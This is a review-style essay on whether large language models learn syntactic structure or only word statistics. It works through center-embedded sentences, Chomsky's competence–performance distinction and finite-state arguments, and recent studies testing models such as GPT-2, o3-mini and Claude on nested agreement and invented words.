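# Do large language models understand syntactic structure or only predict word sequences? Evidence from center-embedding failures

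## Center-embedded sentences and how language models predict words

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. These programs now write fluent, grammatical English, but linguists and computer scientists disagree about what makes this possible. Some think training gives a model something like a grammar, a system of rules for how phrases fit inside one another, while others think a model has only a very detailed record of which words tend to follow which. Most everyday sentences do little to settle the question because both views predict the same behavior for them.

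Center embedding means placing a clause in the middle of another clause, between the outer subject and its verb. In "The cat the dog chased meowed", the clause "the dog chased" sits between "the cat" and "meowed". Linguists have argued about these sentences for more than sixty years because the rules of English appear to allow any number of embedded clauses, but readers get lost as soon as one embedded clause is placed inside another.

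### Building the sentence

The best-known example comes from a 1963 chapter by the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller. It starts from an ordinary sentence:

- Depth 0: The rat ate the malt.

Depth here means the number of clauses nested inside the main clause. English lets a speaker say which rat by putting a relative clause straight after the noun:

- Depth 1: The rat the cat killed ate the malt.

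Now the same thing again, to say which cat:

- Depth 2: The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt.

Most readers get lost somewhere around "killed", but the sentence has a definite meaning, which a reader can find mechanically by working from left to right. The reader puts each noun on a pile. At each verb, the reader takes the top noun off the pile and makes it that verb's subject. If the verb is in a relative clause, the noun now on top is its object.

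| Words reached | Step | Nouns still waiting for a verb |
|---|---|---|
| the rat | put "rat" on the pile | rat |
| the cat | put "cat" on the pile | rat, cat |
| the dog | put "dog" on the pile | rat, cat, dog |
| chased | subject "dog", object "cat" | rat, cat |
| killed | subject "cat", object "rat" | rat |
| ate | subject "rat" | none |
| the malt | object of "ate" | none |

In "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt," the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. The last subject goes with the first verb, so a reader has to match subjects to verbs in reverse order. Computer scientists call a store that returns the most recent item first a stack, or push-down store. In *center-embedding* (2010), the linguist Arnold Zwicky numbers the nouns and verbs in an example with three levels of embedding, which he posted to a linguists' mailing list. The nouns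 run 1, 2, 3, 4 and the verbs run 4, 3, 2, 1. He adds that leaving out "that" before each clause, as the rat sentence does, removes a useful marker of the structure.

Zwicky traces such examples to the nursery rhyme "The House That Jack Built", which reports a similar chain of events in an easier order. In that order, the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog becomes "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt". There are still two relative clauses, one inside the other, but each comes at the end of the clause that contains it. Linguists call this right-branching. Each verb follows its subject with at most "that" in between, so a reader who could remember only the last three or four words would still match every noun to its verb. In the center-embedded version, six words separate "rat" from "ate".

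Left-branching structures are about as easy to understand as right-branching ones. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) compare "John's book's cover" with "the cover that the book that John has has". The two phrases mean the same thing, but only the second, which is center-embedded, is hard to understand. University lecture notes titled *Memory Limits in Sentence Processing* attribute the difference to how many unfinished fragments a reader has to hold in memory. Right- and left-branching structures require only one, however long they grow, while center-embedded structures require several.

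### Knowing a grammar and using it

Chomsky and Miller judged the rat sentence "surely confusing and improbable" but "perfectly grammatical", as quoted in Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025). Counting a sentence as grammatical even though nobody can follow it keeps the grammar simpler. English has a rule that lets a relative clause follow a noun, and the rule applies whether or not the noun is already inside another relative clause. To ban depth 2, a grammarian would have to add a separate rule just to count levels of embedding. It is simpler to leave the depth unlimited and look for the source of the difficulty in the reader.

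This requires distinguishing competence, the knowledge of a grammar, from performance, which is how a speaker uses that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. Chomsky (1965) wrote that a grammar describes the "intrinsic competence" of an ideal speaker-hearer, and that what people actually say is only evidence about it. Similarly, a sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it, and acceptable if speakers find it good. On Chomsky and Miller's account, the rat sentence is grammatical but unacceptable.

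Miller and Chomsky defended the distinction with a comparison to arithmetic. A person may know the rules of multiplication perfectly and still fail to multiply two long numbers in their head. Similarly, two calculating devices could behave identically, both doing only the same short sums, for different reasons. One has the general rules of arithmetic but little working space, while the other has no general rules and was designed for just those sums. Given pencil and paper, the first could do longer sums, but an engineer would have to redesign the second. They argued that people are like the device with the rules, because their performance improves with memory aids, without any new instruction in the rules.

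They also stated the argument mathematically. A context-free grammar G has rules that expand a phrase the same way wherever it occurs, and a number m represents the available memory. A mechanical method can turn G and m into a finite device that finds the structure of any sentence G generates, provided that constructions of the same type nest inside one another no more than m deep. Increasing m lets the device handle deeper nesting with the same rules, and an unlimited stack lets it handle every sentence G generates.

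This argument implies that a language model's failure on deeply embedded sentences does not by itself show that it lacks a grammar. But a theorist who may attribute any inconvenient fact to performance can protect almost any grammar, as critics of the distinction between competence and performance have complained. The argument therefore needs independent evidence of limits on performance, and there is a good deal of it for center embedding.

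### Why people find the sentences hard

Readers can understand center-embedded sentences at depth 1 but mostly fail at depth 2. Hardt cites a 1995 study by Thomas, who asked people to rate the difficulty of sentences on a quick first reading. Thomas called a simple depth-1 sentence easy to understand and wrote that adding one more clause produces "near incomprehensibility". A 1986 study of related constructions in German and Dutch found a similar difference between depth 1 and greater depths.

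Miller and Chomsky attributed this to short-term memory. In 1998 the cognitive scientist Edward Gibson made the idea more precise. In his theory, each partial sentence that is still open adds to the load on a reader's memory. At the word "dog" in the rat sentence, three are open, because "rat", "cat" and "dog" all still lack verbs. The open items also interfere with one another, much as items in a memorized list do. A later version of the theory, which Gibson (2025) calls dependency locality in *Syntax*, emphasizes distance, with two words being harder to connect the further apart they are. In the rat sentence, "dog" is next to its verb, three words separate "cat" from "killed", and six separate "rat" from "ate".

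Depth cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 1982 De Roeck and colleagues remarked that "example-sentences that people that you know produce" have a better chance of acceptance, and most readers understand this remark without noticing that it has depth 2. Difficulty evidently also depends on which clauses are nested and which words they contain. *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German* offers a rival to the memory account. It attributes part of the human pattern to experience with a particular language, because English readers tend to accept a depth-2 sentence with a verb missing and German readers do not.

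Whatever the cause, people avoid these sentences. In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Karlsson (2007) analyzed 119 genuine examples of depth 2 or more from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest written examples, thirteen in all, reached depth 3. Even depth 2 was practically absent from speech. The pattern of the rat sentence, in which the rat is the object of one relative clause and the cat is the object of another inside it, did not occur. Right-branching clauses nest more deeply. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010), a corpus study of four languages, found that writers and speakers avoid more than three levels in simple styles and more than five in complex ones, and that each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before.

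Karlsson concluded that unlimited center embedding is not a central design feature of language in use, and he linked its appearance to writing, in the elaborate prose of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. His counts are hard to dispute, but their implications for grammar are less clear, because Miller and Chomsky had already predicted that such sentences would be rare. They reasoned that people don't use sentences that are equally hard for speaker and hearer, and that languages offer easier paraphrases. For example, a speaker can replace "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious" with "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left." The corpus is therefore equally consistent with an unlimited grammar used by speakers with limited memory and with a grammar that allows embedding only to depth 2 or 3. Gibson devotes a section of his book to whether multiply nested sentences are grammatical,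 and if they are not, a language model that rejects them is correct.

### Predicting the next word

Their scarcity also makes these sentences useful for testing language models, because of how the models learn. A language model's basic training is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. This repeats over an enormous quantity of text, and no one labels the subjects or verbs.

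A program that can do this for one token can give a probability to a whole sentence, by multiplying. If the words of the sentence are w₁ to wₙ, then

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". The products soon become tiny, so researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

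Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and one bit is the surprisal of a fair coin landing heads. Less expected words have higher surprisal. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/8 at the start of a sentence, then "dog" 1/64, then "barked" 1/16. Multiplying these gives the sentence a probability of 1/8192. The words' surprisals are 3, 6 and 4 bits, which add up to 13 bits for the sentence.

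A surprisal of thirteen bits is little evidence about grammar, because long sentences have more surprisal than short ones and rare words have more than common ones. Miller and Chomsky noted that by this measure "vertebrate" carries more information than "man", just because people write it less often. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature being tested, so that length and most of the vocabulary cancel out. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark, contains such pairs for many grammatical features of English.

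The rat sentence yields a minimal pair once its nouns differ in number. After "The rats the cat the dogs chase", the next verb should be "kills" rather than "kill", because "chase" has removed "dogs" from the stack and left "cat" on top, although the nearest noun and the first noun are both plural. If a model gives "kills" a probability of 1/16 and "kill" 1/64, their surprisals are 4 and 6 bits and the model has chosen correctly. If the probabilities are reversed, it has made an error. Guessing would be right half the time. Lampinen, in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), scored models on nested sentences in this way. He also searched the training text of one of them, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. None of his test sentences were in it, and sentences of related structure were very rare, so a model that does well on such items cannot be recalling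 them.

A language model could still be relying on familiar short sequences, which is all the oldest language models did. These models count how often each word follows each run of, say, two words, and predict the next word from those counts. In 1950, Miller and Selfridge produced text from the statistics of three-word sequences. One sample, which begins "family was large dark animal came roaring down the middle of my friends", is nonsense as a whole, although any three consecutive words in it are passable English.

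Counting longer runs of words would help, but the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. Miller and Chomsky took an ordinary sentence about the people who called and wanted to rent a house, in which the subject "people" is the second word and its verb "are" is the seventeenth. To connect them, a counting model must keep track of the preceding 15 words. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁴⁵ such runs, each with its own statistics to estimate. Even if the model recorded only types of word, with about four types possible at each step, there would still be some 10⁹ quantities to learn in a childhood of about 10⁸ seconds. Before this practical objection, Chomsky had made a mathematical one in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, where he argued that no word-by-word process with a finite number of states could be a grammar of English.

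Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that doesn't store a table of word sequences. A transformer uses the same parameters for every sentence. Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than 10⁴⁵. To make each prediction, a transformer can draw on every earlier token in its input through an operation called attention, which calculates how much each of those tokens should contribute. A subject fifteen words back is therefore as available as one two words back.

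This rules out the idea that these models merely look up short word sequences, but it does not show that they use a grammar. A transformer that can use "cat" in the example above can equally use "rats" and "dogs", and nothing in its design specifies which of the three is the subject of the next verb. If it chooses correctly, it has learned to do so from text, and it may have learned either a rule about nested clauses or a simpler heuristic that usually gives the same result. A transformer also passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to handle sentences nested beyond some depth in a single pass, even if it has learned the right rule.

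### What "understanding syntax" can mean

More precisely, the question is whether a model trained to predict tokens matches nouns to verbs by their position in the nested structure, even for combinations of depth and words that were rare in its training text, or by cues that usually accompany structure, such as nearness, frequency and plausibility. Researchers who report that models do or do not "understand syntax" have tested different things.

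Many studies test whether a model prefers grammatical strings, for example by giving "kills" a higher probability than "kill" where the grammar requires "kills". This preference is the easiest ability to measure and is close to what training rewards. However, it may require little information about the rest of the sentence. A model could pick the singular verb without representing that the cat did the killing or that the victims were rats.

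A more demanding test is to ask the model who did what, such as who killed whom. To answer, the model has to assign each verb its own subject and object, which people find very hard at depth 2. The original rat sentence is a poor test because anyone who knows about dogs, cats and rats can answer correctly with the words in any order. A fair test needs participants that could each plausibly have done any of the things described.

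Finally, a model may represent the nested structure internally. Part of its calculations would then act as the stack, keeping "rat" and "cat" apart while the model matches "dog" with its verb, and would influence the output. Correct answers alone cannot establish this. Miller and Chomsky's two calculating devices gave the same answers to every short sum, but only one contained the rules of arithmetic. To tell such devices apart, a researcher has to give them more working space and harder problems, or examine their internal workings.

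## The view that language models only predict word sequences

Many linguists in the tradition that Chomsky founded think a language model is like Miller and Chomsky's calculating device without the rules of arithmetic. The device gets familiar sums right but would fail on longer ones however much paper it had. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics" because they see them as statistical analyses of strings of words. They compare them to Andrei Markov's 1913 analysis of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, which found that vowels and consonants tend to alternate. They argue that the human mind instead builds phrases inside phrases, and that the resulting structure determines what a sentence means.

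This view claims that language models do not explain how humans know a language, and that the models form no nested structures. Much of the evidence for it supports only the first claim. For example, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) survey the debate in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* and note that the models train on thousands of times more text than a child hears. But a model could need all that text and still learn a grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make a similar objection to Bolhuis and colleagues in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, arguing that a system trained on strings may represent more than strings. The second claim needs separate arguments, and the two oldest come from Chomsky.

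### Grammatical and probable sentences

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognize the first as a sentence and the second as a jumble. Chomsky had already used the pair in his 1956 paper, where he noted that people read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second with a falling tone on each word, as they would read a list.

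Chomsky assumed that no two neighboring words in the grammatical sentence had ever occurred together, and the same was presumably true of the jumble. A model that predicts each word from counts of word pairs would then give both strings a probability of zero, so it could not tell them apart. Counting longer runs of words doesn't help, because as the runs get longer, the model excludes more grammatical sentences and still accepts vast numbers of ungrammatical strings. He concluded that how often a string occurs has no general relation to whether it is grammatical.

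Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is no longer good evidence against language models. A model that has learned to treat "colorless" like other adjectives and "ideas" like other plural nouns can give the sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical ordering of the same words, without having seen any of the sentence's word pairs. The sentence is also so famous that any large training text probably contains it.

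The general point survives, and Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, illustrates it with four strings:

| String | Is it correct? | Is it probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | yes | no |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes |
| The a dog saw | no | no |

The lettuce sentence has a center-embedded clause, just like "The cat the dog chased meowed". People can find the lettuce sentence absurd and still see that it is correct. They can also see that "were" is wrong in the sentence about the key, although speakers often make that mistake. Katzir argues that a language model does not distinguish correctness from likelihood because it outputs only probabilities. Fox and Katzir (2024) make the same argument. *Large Language Models* (Müller, 2025) quotes them as saying that this distinction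 and the one between competence and performance are part of "all the best theories of human linguistic cognition".

Fox and Katzir concluded that language models cannot count as a scientific theory of language. Müller agrees that the models are not theories but rejects their argument. He points out that some schools of linguistics deny the distinction between competence and performance and still have theories, even if bad ones.

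The fact that a model outputs probabilities does not show whether it has a grammar. A model might give "were" a low probability after "The key to the cabinets" because it has identified "key" as the subject, or because of some statistical accident involving the nearby words. Katzir's table does show that a low probability for a whole sentence is not evidence that a model treats the sentence as ungrammatical.

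### Counting the states needed for nesting

Chomsky's other argument concerns finite-state devices, which produce or check a sentence one word at a time by moving between a fixed number of internal states. The device's current state is its only record of the earlier words. Models that count word sequences are finite-state devices.

English has constructions in which an early word requires a later one, such as "if" and "then", "either" and "or", or a subject and its verb. A whole sentence can go between the two, and that sentence can contain another such pair. For example, "If either the man who said that it would rain is arriving today or the trains are late, then we should wait" has three pairs, one inside another. After the word "rain", the speaker must still say "is", "or" and "then", in that order. If the rules of English set no limit on this nesting, there is no limit to how many pending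 words a device that follows those rules must be able to keep track of.

The number of possible subject-verb agreement patterns doubles with each added level of center-embedding. A sentence of depth *d* has *d* + 1 nouns that each need a verb, and each noun is singular or plural. At depth 2, there are three nouns and eight possible patterns. For example, the nouns in "The rats the cat the dogs" are plural, singular and plural, so the sentence must continue with verbs such as "chase", "kills" and "eat".

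Now suppose that a device ends up in the same state after "The rats the cat the dogs" as after "The rat the cat the dogs". Only its state affects what it does next, so it must treat the continuation "chase kills eat the malt" in the same way in both cases. But that continuation is correct after "rats" and wrong after "rat", so the device makes a mistake on one of them. The same reasoning applies to any two patterns. To check agreement without error, the device needs a separate state for every pattern, which makes at least 2^(*d*+1) states:

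- 8 at depth 2
- 128 at depth 6
- more than two million at depth 20.

A device with a finite number of states can handle embedding only up to some depth. Chomsky proved more generally that a sentence with *m* dependencies of this kind requires at least 2^*m* states, and concluded that English is not a finite-state language.

The proof depends on unlimited nesting, because any fixed depth needs only finitely many states. Chomsky acknowledged this, remarking that "a list is a trivial finite-state grammar", but he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be of much use. The deepest sentences in Karlsson's collection, at depth 3, have only 16 agreement patterns. A finite-state device or a program with billions of parameters could easily check agreement in all of them.

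The number of states also exaggerates how much a device has to store. Seven on-off switches have 128 settings between them, so a device with one switch for each noun could handle depth 6. It would have to set the switches in the order of the nouns and read them back in reverse, which amounts to having a small stack. The argument therefore does not show that a neural network must fail at nested agreement. It shows that a network has two ways to succeed up to a given depth. It can learn the patterns one by one, or it can organize its memory in something like the way a grammar requires. (Transformers have formal limits of their own, which depend on their design.)

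### Why deep sentences should expose a list of patterns

A learner that stores agreement patterns and one that finds the rule perform differently on sentences deeper than any in the training text. Suppose the text contains every agreement pattern up to depth 2 and nothing deeper, for a total of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 patterns. Both learners would predict the verbs in this text equally well. At depth 3 there are 16 new patterns, which only the rule covers.

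Katzir gives a reason to expect the list. He describes good scientific inference as a choice of the hypothesis *H* that makes the following sum as small as possible, given the data *D*:

|*H*| + |*D* : *H*|

Here |*H*| is the length of the hypothesis, and |*D* : *H*| is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. For a language model, |*D* : *H*| is the total surprisal of the training text. If a short rule for nesting and a long list of patterns give the text the same surprisal, the sum is smaller for the rule because the rule is shorter. Katzir argues that training a language model reduces only the surprisal, and so does not favor the rule.

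Katzir's example is a puzzle in which the strings "aabbbccddd", "abbcdd" and "aaaabccccd" all have as many *c*'s as *a*'s and as many *d*'s as *b*'s. ChatGPT failed to find this pattern, and Katzir says the failure was no accident. He also says that neural networks do better at such problems when training also takes the length of the hypothesis into account. The ChatGPT result comes from an early version, so little can be inferred from it about current models. The argument about training does not depend on that result, but it assumes that ordinary training has no hidden preference for short rules, which only experiments can establish.

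If the argument is right, a language model should do well on shallow sentences made of familiar words and get worse as the nesting becomes deeper or the words less familiar. The pattern of the rat sentence was absent even from Karlsson's collection, so a model that relied on patterns from its training text might already fail at depth 2.

### Whether an error shows missing knowledge

People also fail at depth 2, but linguists do not conclude that they lack the rule. Katzir defends treating language models differently. He argues that the best explanation of human errors separates what a person knows from what the person can manage at the moment. A person who misreads a nested sentence can often get it right with more time. Katzir sees no such separation in a language model and calls its errors "competence errors". If he is right, a model's wrong answer directly reflects what it has learned.

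GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, behaved this way in one exchange. A user asked what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". The correct answer is that the mouse sang, but GPT-3.5 replied that the sentence was too ambiguous to interpret with certainty, and it gave the same answer when the user told it to think longer.

A single exchange is weak evidence, and telling a model to think longer does not necessarily give it more working space. Many newer models have a reasoning mode that writes out intermediate steps before answering, much as a person might use pencil and paper. If a model with unchanged parameters answers correctly only when it can write out these steps, then at least some of its errors without them are errors of performance, by the standard Miller and Chomsky applied to people.

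Katzir also says that there is "no evidence for difficulty in LLMs" with center embedding, where people struggle. This supports his claim about people, because a system that processes these sentences easily is a poor model of human readers. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have only a record of word sequences, which implies that they should fail on deep nesting. Critics of language models also disagree about the facts, since others report failures on center embedding.

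### Tests of a reasoning model

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed report of such failures in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini set to high effort, on 26 prompts, many of them about grammar. They ran the prompts three more times and got similar results.

One series of prompts began with "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". This is a grammatical sentence of depth 1 if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow", meaning that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The model handled it sensibly. The researchers then invented the word "glart", which was both a noun for a group of alien creatures and a verb meaning "please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" has the same structure as the sentence about dogs. When they added another "glarts" at the end, which leaves a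 noun with no role in the sentence, the model called the result grammatical. It also accepted a version with three extra words, and supported its answer with a tree diagram that contained more "glart"s than the string did.

The test is clever because a model cannot have seen strings of "glarts" in its training text, but a general rule about relative clauses would still apply to the new word. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the model "fails to generalize basic phrase structure rules" and that more computing power alone will not easily solve the problem.

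Futrell and Mahowald reply that the prompt tests the ability to talk about grammar, which a speaker can lack while using the grammar well. Many people would find the question confusing, and they were unsure how to answer it themselves, though they are professional linguists. The prompt does not specify whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. A model may also use different internal processes to answer questions about grammar than to write ordinary text. When they tried the prompt on newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended, and its response mentioned the uncertainty about the verb's subject. The string they print is one word shorter than the original, so they may not have repeated the test exactly. They also do not generally endorse judging models by single prompts. Still,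 a correct answer from a newer model counts against the prediction of a lasting barrier.

Two other failures are hard to interpret because people make similar mistakes. Murphy and colleagues asked the model about comparative illusions such as "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine until a reader tries to work out what it compares, since "I" is not a number of athletes. The model accepted that sentence and also "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three subjects but only two verbs. When the researchers asked for a tree diagram of the second sentence, the model inserted another "met". But English readers also tend to accept depth-2 sentences with a verb missing, so this error does not distinguish a system without a grammar from a human reader with one. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison.

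Given a list of sixteen ordinary sentences, the model correctly rejected all eleven ungrammatical ones, but it also rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical, including "John likes Mary's picture of himself". When they asked it for a sentence that broke a grammatical rule, it produced "Who did who see?", which they counted as a failure because they consider the question grammatical. Many syntacticians would call it ungrammatical, since they treat similar questions, such as "What did who buy?", as violations of a rule about the order of question words.

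Murphy and colleagues suspect that word statistics influenced the model more than any internal representation of structure did. Their prompts cannot confirm this, because a wrong answer does not show which process produced it. They also call their sample small and their study preliminary. The study does show that a 2025 reasoning model could misjudge short sentences even with room to work through them, so a lack of room is unlikely to explain its failures.

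### Languages that no human could learn

Critics also object that language models can learn languages unlike any human one. Linguists have constructed "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on word counts instead of phrases. In one, the position of "not" depends on whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. No known human language works like this. Bolhuis and colleagues cite brain-imaging experiments in which people learned both possible and impossible rules, and a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible ones. They argue that language models learn both kinds equally well and therefore reveal nothing about how children learn language.

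Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training versions of GPT-2, a small early transformer, on English and on altered forms of it. Wang and Ma (2026) write in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* that the models performed worse the more impossible the language was. Bolhuis and colleagues object that the worst results came from text with randomly shuffled words, which has no structure and is not a language. They say the altered forms with rules produced little or no difference, and other researchers found that models learned reversed English as well as normal English.

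Wang and Ma ran their own comparison with a small GPT-2 model. Its loss (the average surprisal per token) was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed English as on normal English. With the odd-or-even rule for negation, the model did clearly worse than on normal English when the training set was small and simple, but almost as well when it was a larger set of natural text. They trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

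The negation rule is a better test than reversing sentences, because phrases stay nested when a sentence is reversed, so a learner suited to hierarchical structure might still cope with reversed English. The negation rule depends on whether a number of words is odd or even, not on phrases, and the model had little extra difficulty with it on natural text. That result supports only the critics' claim about people. A learner flexible enough to acquire either kind of rule could still acquire the hierarchical kind from English text.

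## The view that learning to predict words teaches a model grammar

Other researchers think that language models do acquire hierarchical rules from text, because such rules help them predict the next word. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give the fullest recent defense of this view in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries from supporters and critics. Futrell and Mahowald answered them in a separate response, which includes replies to Bolhuis and Murphy.

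Suzuki and Sugawara divide the debate into three camps. One considers language models irrelevant to the study of human language, another thinks they make traditional grammatical theory obsolete, and the third uses them to test and refine existing theories. Futrell and Mahowald belong to the third camp. They think that models have learned a good deal of grammatical structure, and that linguistic theory is still the best description of that structure.

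### From strings to structure

Futrell and Mahowald trace much of the skepticism about language models to a single argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman":

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like the older models that count word sequences, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterize such a system.
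4. Therefore, language models do not model language in the sense of step 1.

Proponents of this view reject the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4. Step 2 is about what a model learns from, whereas Chomsky's argument was about models that record only how often words follow one another. A model can learn from strings and still represent more than strings, just as people learn to speak from sounds but can represent more than patterns of sound.

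Nor does it matter that a language model outputs probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a grammar can have probabilities attached to its rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a grammar builds the subject of a sentence in one of two ways:

- with probability 0.9, "the" and a noun
- with probability 0.1, "the" and a noun, then another subject and a verb.

The first rule gives "the rat". The second gives "the rat the cat killed", in which "the cat" is the inner subject. Because the inner subject comes from the same two rules, the grammar can also produce "the rat the cat the dog chased killed". The probability of a subject with exactly *d* levels of embedding is 0.9 × 0.1^*d*, which is 0.09 at depth 1, 0.009 at depth 2 and less than one in a billion at depth 9. This grammar makes deep embedding extremely improbable, but it has no limit on depth and matches every noun to its verb.

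A small experiment supports the more general point about learning from strings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, invented a language of seven-token sequences. Some sequences contained the group BAA and others the group ABA, where A and B each stand for any of twenty tokens. Tokens of type M appeared with BAA but never with ABA, and tokens of type N did the opposite. Both groups contain two A's and one B, so a learner cannot tell M from N by counting which tokens occur together and has to use the order of the tokens in the group.

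Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to fill in hidden tokens. After 4,000 training steps its internal representations had begun to separate A from B, and by step 39,200 they also separated M from N. In a control language where every group was ABA, the representations never separated M from N, even with fifteen times as much training. The model had evidently learned from strings alone which tokens go with a whole group. This is still far from center embedding, because the groups are three neighboring tokens, which a finite-state device could recognize. The model also had access to the tokens on both sides of each hidden token, unlike a next-token predictor.

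The label "strawman" fits some critics better than others. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that the models lack structure because they are statistical. Katzir instead claims that training does not favor a short rule over a long list of patterns, which could be true even of a network that can represent the rule.

### Why prediction rewards tracking the subject

Futrell and Mahowald also give a reason to expect that training will lead a model to grammatical structure. To predict well, a model needs a compressed summary of the words so far that keeps whatever helps predict later words. They illustrate this with an example from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144… in decimals, with 144 repeating forever, so anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without calculating the digits before it. If sentences have grammatical structure,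 it offers a similar shortcut, and a model that finds it will predict better.

How much better depends on the sentence. Take "The keys that the man holds are", and imagine two predictors that have reached the word "holds". One matches the next verb to the nearest noun, "man", and gives "are" a probability of only 0.1. The other matches it to the subject, "keys", and gives "are" a probability of 0.9. When "are" arrives, their surprisals are:

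- nearest noun: −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits
- subject: −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits

Tracking the subject therefore lowers surprisal by about 3.2 bits, and training adjusts a model's parameters to lower surprisal. But in "The keys that the men hold are", the nearest noun is also plural, so both predictors give "are" a probability of 0.9 and tracking the subject makes no difference.

The average reward for tracking the subject is the saving multiplied by how often the two rules disagree. If they disagree in one sentence out of a hundred, the reward is about 0.03 bits per sentence. For a type of sentence that occurs once in a million, it is only about three millionths of a bit. Since Karlsson found so few sentences of depth 2, training on ordinary text gives a model almost no direct reward for handling them correctly.

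A model could still succeed at depth 2 by applying a rule learned from common sentences. Tracking the subject also helps predict the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and sentences like that are much more frequent. But a model might learn only to ignore a noun that follows "to", a rule that also fits those sentences but wouldn't help with "The rats the cat the dogs chase".

Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on English-like text where every subject stood right next to its verb. The nearest noun was therefore always the subject, so the hierarchical rule, that a verb agrees with its subject, predicted the text no better than the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". Something other than the text must have led them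 to favor the hierarchical rule.

Futrell and Mahowald see this as part of a broader discovery about neural networks. As networks grow, their performance on new data can get worse and then improve again once they have enough parameters to memorize all their training data. Statisticians used to expect networks that large to memorize the data and then fail on new data. Futrell and Mahowald attribute the improvement to a soft bias toward simple solutions, which comes largely from the way training adjusts the parameters. If they are right, Katzir's argument is seriously weakened.

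However, a solution that is simple for a network need not be a short grammar. Researchers have studied one kind of simplicity called low sensitivity, which means that a small change to the input rarely changes the output. Deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s is as sensitive as a task can be, because changing any digit reverses the answer. Transformers can represent this rule but seldom learn it in training. Nested agreement is much less sensitive, since changing "cat" to "cats" affects only the verb that goes with it. A preference for low sensitivity therefore should not stop a model from learning the hierarchical rule, but it doesn't particularly favor that rule either, because making the verb agree with the nearest noun is no more sensitive.

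### Knowledge that a model applies unreliably

Even a model that has learned to track subjects may not do so every time. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this with GPT-2 and phrases like "the keys to the cabinet". GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one when the subject was plural, but did so 79 percent of the time when the subject was singular. Human accuracy on the task is 85 percent.

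A second comparison of the same data keeps the verb the same and changes the subject. GPT-2 gave "is" a higher probability after a singular subject than after a plural one in every case, including those where it gave "are" a higher probability than "is". The subject's number therefore affected the prediction even when the prediction was wrong.

This can happen if a model weighs several cues against one another. Suppose that after "The rats the cat the dogs chase", a model's information about structure favors "kills" over "kill" by 4 to 1, but the nearby plural words favor "kill" by 8 to 1. If the model multiplies these odds, it will make "kill" twice as probable as "kills". It makes this error even though it has information about which noun is the subject, and it would answer correctly if the misleading cue were weaker.

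This suggests a qualified version of the view, in which models have grammatical knowledge but apply it unreliably. In their response, Futrell and Mahowald concede that the structures a model assigns to sentences "can be wrong" and that models do not always generalize as people seem to. They deny that this means the models have no grammar.

Linguists describe human errors in much the same way when they separate competence from performance. Fox and Katzir deny that networks have any such division. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can draw the line inside a network, between the information its internal states contain and how well a simple readout extracts it. They also argue that linguists don't observe human competence directly but infer it from performance, including speakers' judgments about sentences, and could do the same for a network.

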